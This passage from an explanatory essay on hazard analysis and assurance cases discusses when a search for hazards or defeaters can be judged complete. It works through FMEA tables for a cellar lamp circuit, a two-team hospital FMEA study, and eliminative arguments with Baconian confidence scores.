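# When to stop looking for hazards and defeaters: completeness criteria from FMEA to safety cases

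## What it means to finish a search for hazards or defeaters

Hazard analysis aims to list the ways a system could cause harm before any accident happens. Engineers do it for aircraft, chemical plants and software. If a regulator or customer wants more than the list, the engineers also write an assurance case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system has some property such as safety. Reviewers then search the argument for weak points and list them as reasons to doubt it. In both searches, someone has to decide that the list is long enough, but the items that would prove that decision wrong are ones nobody has written down.

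### A drone and its battery

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes an assurance case for a small drone that includes the requirement "The battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight." Suppose the planned flight needs 60% of a full charge and the battery monitor shows 90% before take-off.

One hazard for this drone is being in the air without enough charge to reach a landing place. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss if the environment is bad enough. The hazard can occur without a loss if the drone drops into the grass of an empty field, but if it falls on a playground it may injure a child.

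A failure mode is a specific way in which a part or function can fail. For example, the monitor can stick at one value, or a cell in the battery can go dead. Leveson and Thomas treat failure modes as causes of hazards, and they list confusing the two as a common mistake. In their examples, "brake failure" is a cause, while an aircraft too close to another aircraft is a hazard. Their reason for the distinction is that an analyst who starts from broken parts will overlook the cases in which nothing breaks. A pilot who misjudges the length of the mission, for instance, can strand the drone over the playground with every component working as designed.

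Definitions of a hazard differ, so a list can be complete under one definition and have large gaps under another. Guidance on the website of EASA, the European aviation regulator, describes a hazard as a dormant potential for harm and counts natural features such as terrain. Leveson and Thomas leave out states of the environment that the designers cannot control, so they would list a drone flying too close to a hill but not the hill itself. Ladkin, in the undated chapter *Definitions and Terminology*, points out that if a hazard is anything that could cause an accident in some reachable environment, the routine flight of an airliner is a hazard too. Leveson and Thomas avoid this by including only states that the designers want to prevent. The narrower definition, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, helps by limiting the list to things that designers can act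 on.

### From the system to the argument about it

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and inferences. In the drone example, the claim is that the charge is sufficient, and the evidence is the reading of 90%. The inference connects them with the rule that a reading well above the planned need means the drone can finish its flight.

Good reasoning can still go wrong. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) write such reasoning as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. They draw attention to the ellipsis because the set of defeaters is never completely known.

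A defeater, then, is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

- A rebutting defeater is information that makes the claim false. A cell is dead, and the battery can deliver only half of what the flight needs.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. In the example that Gohar and colleagues give, the monitor is uncalibrated. The reading of 90% may be wrong, though the battery could still be full.
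- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence standing and breaks the step from evidence to claim. The reading is correct, but a strong headwind will make the flight cost far more than 60%. The drone may get home or may not, and the reading no longer settles which.

Rebutting and undercutting defeaters are easy to confuse. A rebutting defeater means the claim must be false, whereas an undercutting defeater means the argument gives no adequate reason to believe the claim, which may still be true. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, does not find the classification very helpful, although he wants tools that help reviewers propose defeaters systematically. The classification is modestly useful in a search because it gives three places to look, but it doesn't indicate how many defeaters there are in each.

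A defeater is to an argument what a hazard is to a system, according to Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. Rushby retells an example of Bertrand Russell's that shows how an argument can fail even when its conclusion is true. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so her reason for believing it is worthless. Similarly, if a drone's battery monitor is stuck at 90% and the battery happens to hold 90%, the drone is not in the hazardous state, but the argument that relies on the monitor has still failed.

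A hazard can also exist without defeating a particular claim. A drone that loses its radio link and drifts into the path of a helicopter is in a hazardous state, but this does not affect the claim about its battery. The same hazard is, however, a rebutting defeater for the wider claim that the drone is safe to fly. Goodenough (2015) uses the presence of a hazard as his example of a rebutting defeater in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*.

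Because of this overlap, one search can help the other. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some defeaters may reveal hazards that nobody had considered. For example, a reviewer who asks whether the monitor is calibrated will soon ask how the pilot would learn in mid-air that the charge is low, which is a question about the drone itself.

Rushby distinguishes two ways an assurance case can be inadequate: some of its evidence may be weak, or it may have overlooked a legitimate concern. Officials and the press tend to confuse the two and blame any embarrassing failure on too little testing. A thousand successful flights on calm days would strengthen the evidence that a 90% charge is enough on a calm day, but would not address a headwind that nobody had thought of. A search for hazards or defeaters is meant to find these overlooked concerns.

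### Three questions about a list

In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks what he calls the completeness question in two parts, "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" People who disagree about whether a search is complete are often answering different questions.

One of them is about absolute completeness, meaning whether the list contains every hazard or defeater there is. Goodenough and colleagues think that no analysis will achieve this, because a system's surroundings change and people use it in ways that nobody imagined. According to the University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards*, guidance for robots and autonomous systems, it is not possible to prove that all hazards have been correctly identified. A list could still be absolutely complete by luck, as Alice was right, but its makers would have no way of knowing.

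The next question is whether the list is complete relative to some model. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) finds it odd to hear that completeness is impossible, because any decent method of hazard analysis comes with some test of relative completeness. He recommends stating an objective criterion and showing that the list contains every possible hazard under it. The team should then ask what the criterion leaves out. One way to get a criterion is to write down all the objects in the system, with their properties and relations, and count as hazards only what can be described in those terms.

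Suppose a toy model of the drone has three variables: the charge is above or below the planned 60%; the monitor reads too high, correctly or too low; and the motors are running or stopped. An analyst can examine all 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible states, mark the hazardous ones and prove that none is missing. The state with ample charge, a correct reading and running motors looks safest. Adding wind, either calm or strong, doubles the number of states to 24 and splits that state in two. In the strong-wind version, the drone's battery runs flat on the way home. The first table was complete by its own criterion, but it missed this hazard because wind was not one of its variables.

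Relative completeness means only having found everything that a given list, vocabulary or model can express. FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), a table with a row for each way in which each listed part can fail, can be complete in this sense. But a full table is no evidence that the list of parts and failures was right, and Ladkin wrote in 2005 that FMEA cannot answer the completeness question. Completeness is even harder to achieve for defeaters, because an argument has no parts list and someone can always think of another reason it might fail.

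Drew Rae, whom Ladkin quotes later in the same discussion, objects that internal completeness is settled only for a team that can build a complete causal model of the system and keep it accurate. The objection is fair. It shifts the doubt from the list to the model, but that is still some progress because a reviewer can inspect a written model and notice that it omits wind. Taylor's *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from the Danish laboratory Risø, similarly says that the analyst should know which types of hazard he has found and which he has yet to investigate.

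A team can reasonably stop searching without a complete list, and people decide whether it has done enough by judging either the search or the list. Paul Bennett, in the same discussion, judges the search. He holds that engineers owe only their best efforts with up-to-date and accepted techniques, though a team can meet that standard and still miss a fatal hazard. Other standards apply to the list. New Zealand's 2016 regulations, as quoted in the textbook chapter *investigating and managing uncertainty in occupational health and safety*, require a business to identify hazards that could give rise to "reasonably foreseeable risks". In its procedure *Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2007, since archived), the British Ministry of Defence aimed to identify "all credible hazards". By these standards, a team that overlooks even one such hazard has failed, however hard it worked. The word "credible"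 is the weak point, because the people who made the list often also decide which hazards are credible.

The answers to these questions can differ. The twelve-state table is complete under its own model, but stopping there would be reckless because it leaves out wind, which anyone who has flown a drone knows about. A hobbyist flying a foam drone over her own empty field can reasonably stop after five minutes, even though her list isn't complete under any model.

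### Stopping rules and their two errors

A stopping rule is a stated condition under which a search ends. Ladkin's chapter of definitions applies the term to inquiries into the causes of an accident, which must end somewhere to be useful because each cause has further causes. He pairs it with a rule for selecting which factors to consider, because no project can examine every object in the world. Different pairs of rules give different causal histories of the same accident. Similarly, two competent teams can analyze the same drone and list different hazards, even if both follow their own rules correctly.

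A completeness criterion can serve as a stopping rule, such as "stop when all twelve states have a verdict". Many stopping rules, such as "stop on Friday", have nothing to do with completeness. "Stop after three meetings that produce nothing new" is also not a completeness criterion, but it at least depends on what the search finds.

A stopping rule can end the search before a serious hazard or defeater is found. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Inadequate hazard identification* calls an unidentified hazard "a potential accident waiting to happen". Later steps in the safety process offer little protection against it, because engineers assess and control the risks already on the list. A stopping rule can also keep people working on trivial items. Gohar and colleagues stress that finding defeaters is laborious, and it depends on the judgement and creativity of analysts whose time is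 limited. Some organisations do a single round of searching, while others return repeatedly to the riskier parts of the argument.

The second error also makes the first more likely. Leveson and Thomas advise grouping system-level hazards when there are more than about seven to ten, because needless detail makes a list harder to review and omissions harder to see. For example, a reviewer reading two hundred entries on battery connectors may not notice that the list leaves out weather.

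In principle, a search should continue as long as it is expected to save more than it costs. Suppose another hour of the drone team's time costs $300 and a crash costs $10,000. The hour pays for itself if it has at least a 3% chance of finding something that would otherwise have caused a crash. But this chance concerns items nobody has seen yet, so the team has to estimate it from something else or guess. Teams may also be tempted to stop early, because wasted hours appear in this month's budget while a missed hazard may go unnoticed for years.

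In civil aviation, developers of aircraft software know in advance which assurance objectives they must meet to finish. Committees chose the 71 objectives in DO-178C, the guideline for assuring this software. Rushby reports that all 71 apply where a failure could be catastrophic, and that 69, 62 and 26 apply at the successively milder levels. When he wrote, he knew of no aircraft accident or serious incident that anyone had traced to a flaw in software development, though he admitted that nobody understood well why the guideline works. Some accidents did implicate flawed requirements, which fall under a different set of guidelines. In those cases, the developers could have met every DO-178C objective and the fault would still have been there.

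A search can end when someone finishes a checklist of this kind, fills a table or reaches a Friday deadline, and these endings justify very different degrees of confidence in what the search has found. We should therefore ask what ends any search, whether of a lamp circuit or the safety case for a frontier AI system, and what that ending guarantees.

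## A lamp circuit in an FMEA table

The US military introduced failure mode and effects analysis in 1949, as Perreault and Gallegos recount in *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2026). In each row of the table, the analyst records what the failure would do to the rest of the system, how someone would notice it, and what would prevent it or limit the damage.

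The circuit for a lamp over a cellar staircase is a small example. It has four items: a mains supply with its circuit breaker, a wall switch, the wiring, and a lamp with a filament bulb. For now it has one operating phase, an evening's use, in which someone turns the lamp on and later off.

### Nine rows

The supply can give no voltage or low voltage. The switch can stick open, stick closed or develop a high resistance. The wiring can break, leaving the circuit open, or it can short. The lamp can fail open when its filament breaks, or it can burn dim. That makes 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 9 failure modes, and each gets a row. Five of the nine rows might look like this.

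| Item and failure mode | Effect | How someone notices | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply: no voltage | The stairs are dark | Other lights in the house are out too | A torch at the top of the stairs |
| Switch: stuck closed | Nobody can turn the lamp off at the switch | The lamp stays lit with the switch at "off" | Turn off the breaker and replace the switch |
| Switch: high resistance | The light is weak and the switch heats up | The switch plate feels warm | Replace the switch |
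| Wiring: short | A large current heats the cable until the breaker trips | The light goes out and the breaker lever is down | The breaker |
| Lamp: open | The stairs are dark | Other lights work, but this bulb's filament is broken | A spare bulb |

The column on how a failure is noticed is harder to fill in than it looks, because different failures can share a symptom. Low voltage, a high-resistance switch and an ageing bulb all give a weak light, but only the switch might start a fire. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (MIL-STD-1629A, 1980) tells analysts to consider whether a more important or more likely failure could produce the same symptoms. The Department withdrew the standard in 1998, but it sets out the procedure step by step.

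### When the table is full

The table is complete when it has a row for every combination of an item at the chosen level of detail, a failure mode on the agreed list for that item, and an operating phase. Anyone can check this by counting the rows. The lamp has nine failure modes and one operating phase, so it needs nine rows. If the analyst adds bulb replacement as a second phase, it needs eighteen.

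The Department of Defense goes further and asks for "all predictable failure modes" at each level the analyst examines, which nobody can check by counting. To help, it supplies a list of conditions to try on every output. The analyst asks whether the item could operate too early, fail to start when it should, work intermittently, fail to stop when it should, cut out while running, or give a degraded output. The last entry is any other condition that the particular system makes possible.

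The lamp table has gaps when checked against these prompts. The switch's three modes cover failing to start, failing to stop and degraded output, and sticking open can also stand for cutting out. But no row covers contacts that flicker or a switch that closes by itself. The nine-row table is therefore incomplete by the military list, though it is complete by its own. Two more rows would fix that, but the entry for "other" conditions would still be open.

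The current international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), says the purpose of the analysis is to establish how items or processes might fail to perform their function. It also explains how to tailor the analysis to different applications, so two teams can follow the standard and fill in different tables. Carmakers have a 2019 handbook from the Automotive Industry Action Group and the VDA, the German industry association. Perreault and Gallegos single out one refinement in the handbook, a set of tie-breaking rules for ranking failures. These rules help a team choose which rows of the table to work on, but they can't show whether any rows are missing.

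One check in the military standard looks like a numerical test of completeness. The analyst gives each failure mode a ratio, the fraction of the part's failures that take that form, and the ratios add up to one if the list contains every mode. Suppose a manufacturer examines 100 failed switches and finds 45 stuck open, 30 stuck closed and 15 with high resistance. The ratios add up to 0.9, so the analyst would look for what caused the other tenth of the failures and find those flickering contacts. Where no data exist, however, the Department of Defense lets analysts estimate the ratios by judgement. An analyst who has thought of only three modes can then divide 100% among them, and the ratios will add up to one even if she has missed a mode.

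### What keeps the table finite

Counting rows works as a completeness check only because somebody has fixed the list of parts, the list of failure modes and the level of detail, and has agreed to consider failures one at a time.

The list of parts leaves out the staircase and the person using it, so a box on the third step has no row in the table. The Department of Defense requires the final report to name each omitted item and give a reason. This works well for parts left out on purpose, but the team can't list a part that everyone forgot. The department's standard also excludes software, so the program inside a smart switch would have no row either.

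The level of detail can also hide failures. In the lamp table, the breaker is part of the supply, whose only failure modes are no voltage and low voltage. The row for a short circuit relies on the breaker to trip, but no row covers a jammed breaker. One level down, the breaker would be an item with its own failure modes. The Department of Defense has analysts go deeper where a failure could kill, cause severe injury or end the mission, and otherwise lets them stop at the level where people repair or replace items. Its guidance on tailoring also names funding, schedule and complexity as influences on the level of detail, so a smaller budget can produce a shorter table that still counts as complete.

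Considering failures one at a time is the assumption that saves the most work, but it can miss accidents that need two failures. If only the filament breaks, the householder can turn the switch off and change the bulb safely. If only the switch sticks closed, the lamp stays lit when the householder tries to turn it off, which reveals the fault. If both happen, the lamp is dark and the socket is live even with the switch set to "off", so the person changing the bulb may get a shock. None of the nine rows describes this accident. An analyst who had listed bulb replacement as an operating phase could have found it in a single row, because a dead bulb is normal in that phase and the stuck switch is then the only failure.

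The Department of Defense standard covers some double failures. If a failure would go undetected, the analyst must consider what further effects a second failure would have. She must also consider what happens if a safety device fails when it is needed, which would catch the jammed breaker. The standard also calls for identifying any multiple failures that could be catastrophic or critical, but a worksheet with one failure per row is little help in finding them.

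Checking every pair of failure modes would be easy for the lamp. Its nine modes form 36 pairs. In six of these, both modes belong to the same item, as when a switch is stuck both open and closed. That leaves 30 pairs across different items. A system with 1,000 failure modes has 499,500 pairs in all. At one minute each, checking them would take 8,325 hours, or about four years of one analyst's working time. The same system has more than 166 million combinations of three.

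Double failures can be expected fairly often even when each pair is unlikely, so rarity is a poor reason to skip pairs, though it is the usual excuse. If each of the 1,000 modes has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in a given year, any particular pair has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in the same year, but the expected number across all 499,500 pairs is about 0.5 a year. Most would be harmless, and prompt repairs would keep many from overlapping, but the analyst can't tell which pairs are harmless without looking at them.

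### Two teams, one hospital process

The analyst can list the lamp's parts from a circuit diagram, but hospital staff who analyze a process of care have to draw the diagram first. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested whether two teams doing this kind of analysis would reach the same results.

The teams came from two teaching hospitals in one English health trust and included doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Both analyzed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong. The organizers gave both teams the same start point, end point and ground rules. They led the teams through the steps and recorded the results but did not join the discussion, and each team had to reach consensus at every step.

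The two teams drew similar maps of the process. One map had eight main steps and the other ten, and both included prescribing, giving and monitoring the drugs. The teams differed much more in what they wrote under those steps.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

Shebl reports the overlap in failures as 17%, which is 17 out of the 100 entries on both lists. The lists contain 83 different failures, so the shared portion is closer to 20%. Either way, each team missed 33 failures that the other found. Each had a finished table, and neither table contained any hint of the other team's 33. (An overlap like this can also be used to estimate what both teams missed, as a later section shows.)

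Team membership probably explains part of the difference. Team 1 had a laboratory manager and gave laboratory analysis its own step, while Team 2 had four pharmacists to Team 1's two and included two pharmacy reviews. Shebl could not match the teams for experience. Some of the mismatch may also come from one team splitting up a failure that the other described broadly. One pair of teams can't show how much teams usually disagree, and engineers with a standard catalogue of switch failures would presumably agree more. Still, the hospital teams listed roughly the same steps, so they disagreed mostly about the failure modes, for which they had no fixed list.

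The teams also disagreed about which failures to fix. They scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and the product is its risk priority number. Some hospitals act only on failures above a chosen number, which is a stopping rule for repairs. Team 1's highest number was 168, and 34 of Team 2's failures scored at least that much. With a cut-off of 200, Team 1 would have fixed nothing. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, adds that the teams did not agree on the five most important failures.

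Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, also compared the teams' lists with 22 relevant incident reports that the trust had collected over three years. Thirteen described types of failure that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two involved the wrong route for the drug and seven involved doses that patients never received. An omitted dose is a plain case of failing to operate at the right time, one of the conditions to check on the military list. Staff don't report every error, so the 22 reports are a limited sample. But the trust's own database could have supplied the missing rows, and Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams are likely to need information beyond their own experience.

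Using a second team as a routine check would take a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes a later estimate by the same three researchers that an average healthcare FMEA takes 96 person-hours, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings.

### Four rows from a medical device company

An FMEA table with no missing rows may still contain useless ones. In their paper for INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, Perreault and Gallegos examine four rows from one medical device manufacturer's FMEAs.

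One row concerned a processor that might be too slow for a new image-stabilizing feature. The team scored it 8 for severity, 5 for probability and 1 for detection, and listed tests on extreme images as the means of detection. Multiplying the scores gave 40, which the company judged acceptable. The tests proved ineffective, and the company had to correct the problem in a later release. A detection score of 5 would have raised the total to 200.

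The temperature monitor should warn the user that an overheated system is about to shut down. In the monitor's row, the team mistakenly entered the shutdown as the failure mode, although the system was designed to shut down, and did not list a missing warning.

The row for some on-screen controls lists the same phrase as both the failure mode and its cause. The controls came from an earlier product, and the team knew before filling in the row that no action would follow. Team members called the work a "paperwork exercise".

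The last row covered an algorithm, partly based on AI, that marks borders in live video. The team relied on system testing to detect wrong borders, but the tests were useless until developers had trained the algorithm on sample clips. Nobody could predict when the training would be good enough, and the project ran late.

All four rows would count towards a full table. Perreault and Gallegos chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how common bad rows are, and none shows a failure mode that the team missed altogether. They propose analyzing only the parts of a design that are new, unique or difficult, where "difficult" includes old parts in changed conditions. The team would then have skipped the row on the controls. It would also have stopped listing parts to analyze sooner, relying on a judgement that the remaining parts are proven. Perreault and Gallegos report positive results from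 industry but leave the details to a future paper.

### What FMEA leaves to other methods

FMEA can fairly be defended against some of these complaints, because it was never claimed to cover interactions, wrong requirements or misuse. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, use it to find hazardous failures at single points. For hazardous events in the system as a whole, they use fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes behind it, and STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. BSI (2006), the British edition of an earlier IEC standard, has separate clauses on common-cause failures, human factors and software errors, and another on the "Limitations and deficiencies of FMEA".

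An FMEA done to the Department of Defense standard does not catch wrong requirements, because analysts derive the failure modes from the requirements as stated. If the requirement for the cellar lamp specifies a bulb too weak to show the bottom step, a lamp that meets it has not failed, and the table will have no row for someone falling there. Misuse is a partial exception, because the standard also calls for analysts to consider an operator's probable wrong responses to an abnormal indication. This would cover a householder who keeps resetting a tripped breaker, but not one who hangs washing from the cable.

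Engineers who accept this division of labour can still use a full FMEA table, as long as someone does the other analyses. But this defence doesn't cover the omitted doses. Failing to give a dose is a single failure in a step that both hospital teams had drawn on their maps, and FMEA's defenders say its job is to find such failures.

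## The same lamp circuit in an eliminative argument

The FMEA of the cellar lamp started from its parts, whereas an eliminative argument starts from a claim, such as "the light turns on", and supports it by listing reasons it could be false and ruling them out one by one. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein trace the idea to Francis Bacon in *Eliminative Induction* (2013). They argue that a successful test raises confidence only if someone can name the doubt it removes.

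Arguing this way is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports a belief one already holds. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

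### Four reasons the stairs might be dark

Goodenough and colleagues demonstrate the method on the keypad of a medical device and on a small computer program, but the cellar lamp is an equally good example. Suppose the householder claims at six o'clock that the light will turn on when she flips the switch at eight, and that she counts a weak light as on.

The first column below lists the four reasons for doubt she gets from the FMEA table. They are rebutting defeaters because any one of them would make the claim false. Flipping the switch at six would test all four at once, but engineers often can't rehearse the event they care about, so in this example she checks each part separately.

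| Reason the light might stay off | Evidence against it | Why the evidence might be wrong | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voltage | A meter shows 230 volts | The meter's display is stuck | A storm cuts the power at seven |
| Switch does not close | A tester beeps when the switch is on | She tested the switch for the landing | Worn contacts close only on some tries |
| Wiring broken or shorted | An electrician's report lists no faults | The report predates last month's repair | A mouse has chewed the cable since |
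| Filament broken | The bulb lights in a table lamp | She tested the spare bulb by mistake | The filament breaks as she puts the bulb back |

The third column contains undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence, and the fourth contains undercutting defeaters, which attack the inference from it.

The argument connects the four checks to the claim with one more inference, that the light turns on if none of these four things is wrong. She can doubt that inference too. She had to take the bulb out of its socket to try it in the table lamp, and she may not have screwed it back in far enough to touch the contact. Every part would then work, but the light on the stairs would not turn on.

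### Why the doubts do not run out

Some eliminative arguments do have something like a parts list. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues consider a program made of four blocks, where a block is a sequence of instructions with one entrance and one exit. They claim that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that makes every execution of that block fail. Only four things can contradict this claim, an egregious error in each of the four blocks, and a test that runs three blocks successfully rules out three of these possibilities. The inference is also safe, because if every block has run successfully, then by definition none has an egregious error.

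Other doubts remain even in this tidy example. Goodenough and colleagues list three about the test: the method of judging success may be wrong, the results may belong to another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be incorrect. The step from the blocks to the whole program is also in doubt, because someone may have missed a block when dividing the program up. The list of blocks limits only the errors to look for, not the ways the test or the list itself could be wrong.

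Every eliminative argument has some version of the missing-block problem. Ruling out each listed doubt supports the claim only if the list contains all the doubts that matter, and a reviewer can doubt that it does. In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues include this doubt in the argument as "Unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified".

The householder can't answer such a doubt with a meter. She needs another argument, perhaps that an experienced electrician went through a standard list of faults with her. But the list may be for a different kind of fitting, and the electrician may remember mainly the faults that people pay him to fix. Diemert and colleagues reason the same way about FMEA. Experienced people and a systematic method are grounds for confidence that a component's failure modes are complete, but some doubt will remain, and they want stakeholders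 to be told about it as a risk. But Millet, Diemert and colleagues observe that published arguments often rely on generic claims such as "All hazards have been identified". Such a claim needs at least as much support as anything below it in the argument.

Answering doubts also produces new ones. Each piece of evidence in the householder's table raised one doubt about the evidence itself and another about what follows from it, so answering her four original doubts led to eight more. If she answers those eight in the same way, she will have sixteen, and after ten rounds of answers she will have 4,096. Some would be repeats, because one faulty meter can spoil several readings. Most would be far-fetched long before the tenth round, but she has to judge for herself when they reach that point.

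A doubt can also come back after she has dealt with it. After the storm at seven, she can't rely on the reading from six and has to doubt the supply again. Goodenough says in his 2015 slides that counter-evidence can "uneliminate" a defeater. Deliberate changes to a system can also raise doubts. In *Using ACs as a Decision Aid*, Goodenough (2024) asks which parts of an assurance case a team can reuse after it patches or upgrades a system. If the householder fits a bulb that she controls from her phone, the report on the wiring is still useful, but the filament test is not, and she has new doubts about the phone.

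### Four out of four, then four out of five

Goodenough and colleagues measure progress with what the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called Baconian probability. If an analyst has identified n reasons for doubt and eliminated i of them, her confidence is i|n, read as "i out of n". Unlike a fraction, 2|4 can't be reduced to 1|2, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves only one. A score of 0|4 means that nobody has yet ruled out any of the four doubts, not that the claim is false.

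The score has little to do with how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose each block of the small program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an egregious error. Before any testing, the chance that the program has none is 99.6%, but the score is 0|4. The test that runs three blocks raises the chance to 99.9% and the score to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the score here because it shows more clearly why the test should raise confidence. When the probability matters, they would put it into the claim, as in "The system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then look for reasons to doubt that claim.

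If the householder counts only the four reasons in her first column, her score is 4|4 once she has done her checks, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. When she then thinks of the loose bulb, the score becomes 4|5. The bulb was just as loose when the score was 4|4, but n includes only the doubts that somebody has thought of.

If she had thought only of the filament and tested the bulb, she would have reached 1|1, which is also total confidence. Stopping at a full score is therefore a poor rule, because the fewer doubts a person has thought of, the easier a full score is to reach. A full score shows only relative completeness, meaning that every doubt on the list has an answer.

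More generally, critics of numerical confidence measures know of little evidence that any such measure gives trustworthy results when practising safety engineers use it. Supporters usually offer an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, and seldom a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Critics have also found cases in which proposed calculations give implausible answers.

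The lamp example can easily produce odd scores. Suppose the householder has checked everything except the filament, for a score of 3|4. If she divides the wiring into ten lengths and checks each one, her score rises to 12|13, though she has learned nothing about the filament. The score also depends on the counting rule. The 2012 report counts every defeater in the argument, whereas the 2013 paper counts only those at or near the ends of branches, because specific doubts there have replaced more general ones. With the eight further doubts in her table still open, the householder scores 4|12 by the older rule and 0|8 by the newer one.

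Goodenough and colleagues concede much of this. In their 2012 report, they warn against comparing scores from different arguments, because the program's 3|4 becomes 1|2 if someone counts the two paths through it instead of the four blocks. They also acknowledge that a simple count ignores that some defeaters are more likely than others, and that the method still needs testing on practical examples. By 2013 they found the denominator "not so interesting" and cared mainly about which doubts remained.

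This is the better way to use the method because the householder has the same eight open doubts under either counting rule, and she can read them and decide that the doubt about the storm matters more than the one about the mouse.

Some users of the method also do without a calculated probability. BlackBerry QNX, a software company, used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system. In earlier certifications it had used Bayesian belief networks, which calculate probabilities. The company calls the newer approach "still not quantitative" and thinks it makes an assurance case more honest, because people can doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. This is a user's impression of its own work, not the result of an experiment of the kind critics have called for.

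### Ending a branch

For any single doubt, it is clear when to stop gathering evidence. Suppose a team doubts a system's reliability and agrees that 15,000 successful tests would remove the doubt. According to Goodenough and colleagues, running 30,000 would add nothing to the Baconian score. Deciding when to stop raising doubts is harder.

In their 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible, and they mark that point with a shaded circle. In the keypad example, experts reviewed the key markings and found no ambiguities. The review might have been deficient, so the next claim is that it followed accepted practice. They have no doubt about this claim, so they give no evidence for it and end the branch there.

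Another branch of the argument relies on logs in which no user made an error. Two doubts remain open in this branch: the users may have been atypical, and so may the conditions of use. The whole argument has six doubts at the ends of its branches, four of which have been eliminated, so it scores 4|6. The shaded circle lets a reader see what the analysts took for granted and disagree with them, though it doesn't improve the review of the keypad.

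A branch can also end at an inference that cannot fail, such as the one from successful blocks to error-free blocks. These inferences are rare outside definitions and mathematics. The householder would have one if she concluded from four sound checks only that her four listed faults were absent, but she wants to know whether the light will turn on.

Weakening a claim can still be a sensible response to a doubt that won't go away. Goodenough and colleagues discuss a system that occasionally fails in the cold. The developers can fix it, or tell customers not to use it below freezing and restrict the claim to match. The householder could likewise claim that the light turns on unless there is a power cut. A storm that cuts the power would then no longer count against the claim, but it would still leave her without light.

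Diemert and colleagues use separate marks for different ways a branch of the argument can end, which a single shaded circle would not distinguish. They write "OK" beside evidence that they accept without further doubt, and they mark a defeater as residual when they accept the doubt itself without further argument. Other marks show evidence that is not yet available and parts of the argument that nobody has developed. One of their examples argues that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. The evidence about temperature gets an "OK", while two doubts about the evidence for the storm's path stay in the diagram as residual.

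A residual doubt is a defeater that a team leaves unresolved, records, and accepts for a stated reason. The householder might accept the mouse defeater because she has lived in the house for twelve years and never seen a mouse. The 2013 paper used the term more loosely, for any defeater not yet eliminated. That usage doesn't distinguish doubts that someone has weighed and accepted from doubts that nobody has examined yet. Bloomfield and colleagues enforce this distinction in their method by treating the claims above an uninvestigated doubt as unsupported and requiring a justification for closing a branch with an assumption or a residual risk.

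Diemert and colleagues consider it somewhat naive to demand that no residual doubt remain, because real systems almost always have doubts that nobody can resolve. They leave it to whoever writes each case to decide how much doubt is tolerable and say the writer should explain why a given combination of evidence deserves low, moderate or high confidence. For a routine that sorts data, they rate the confidence from code inspection and unit tests together as moderate, and a formal proof would raise it to high.

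Their longer example draws on experience with an air traffic management system that Raytheon Canada delivered to the country's air navigation service. If two aircraft in the same airspace use the same identifying code, the software could show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The argument relies partly on simulations to show that the system detects duplicate codes in time, but an analysis of whether the simulations cover the known hazardous scenarios is marked as unavailable. Diemert and colleagues therefore have low confidence in the range of the simulations, and they conclude that they can't resolve the doubt about incoming aircraft with high confidence. They leave out other reasons to doubt the main claim for brevity, which is also a stopping rule, though a harmless one in a journal article.

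How much doubt to accept depends on what someone is about to do. In his 2024 slides, Goodenough asks how much confidence a team needs before a beta test, and for an operational release he notes that more evidence means less risk. If the householder is going to carry a torch down the stairs anyway, she can accept her doubts about the storm, the mouse and the loose bulb. If she is expecting a visitor who can't manage the stairs in the dark, she should at least tighten the bulb.

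## A chemical plant and a textbook example: guide words and system models

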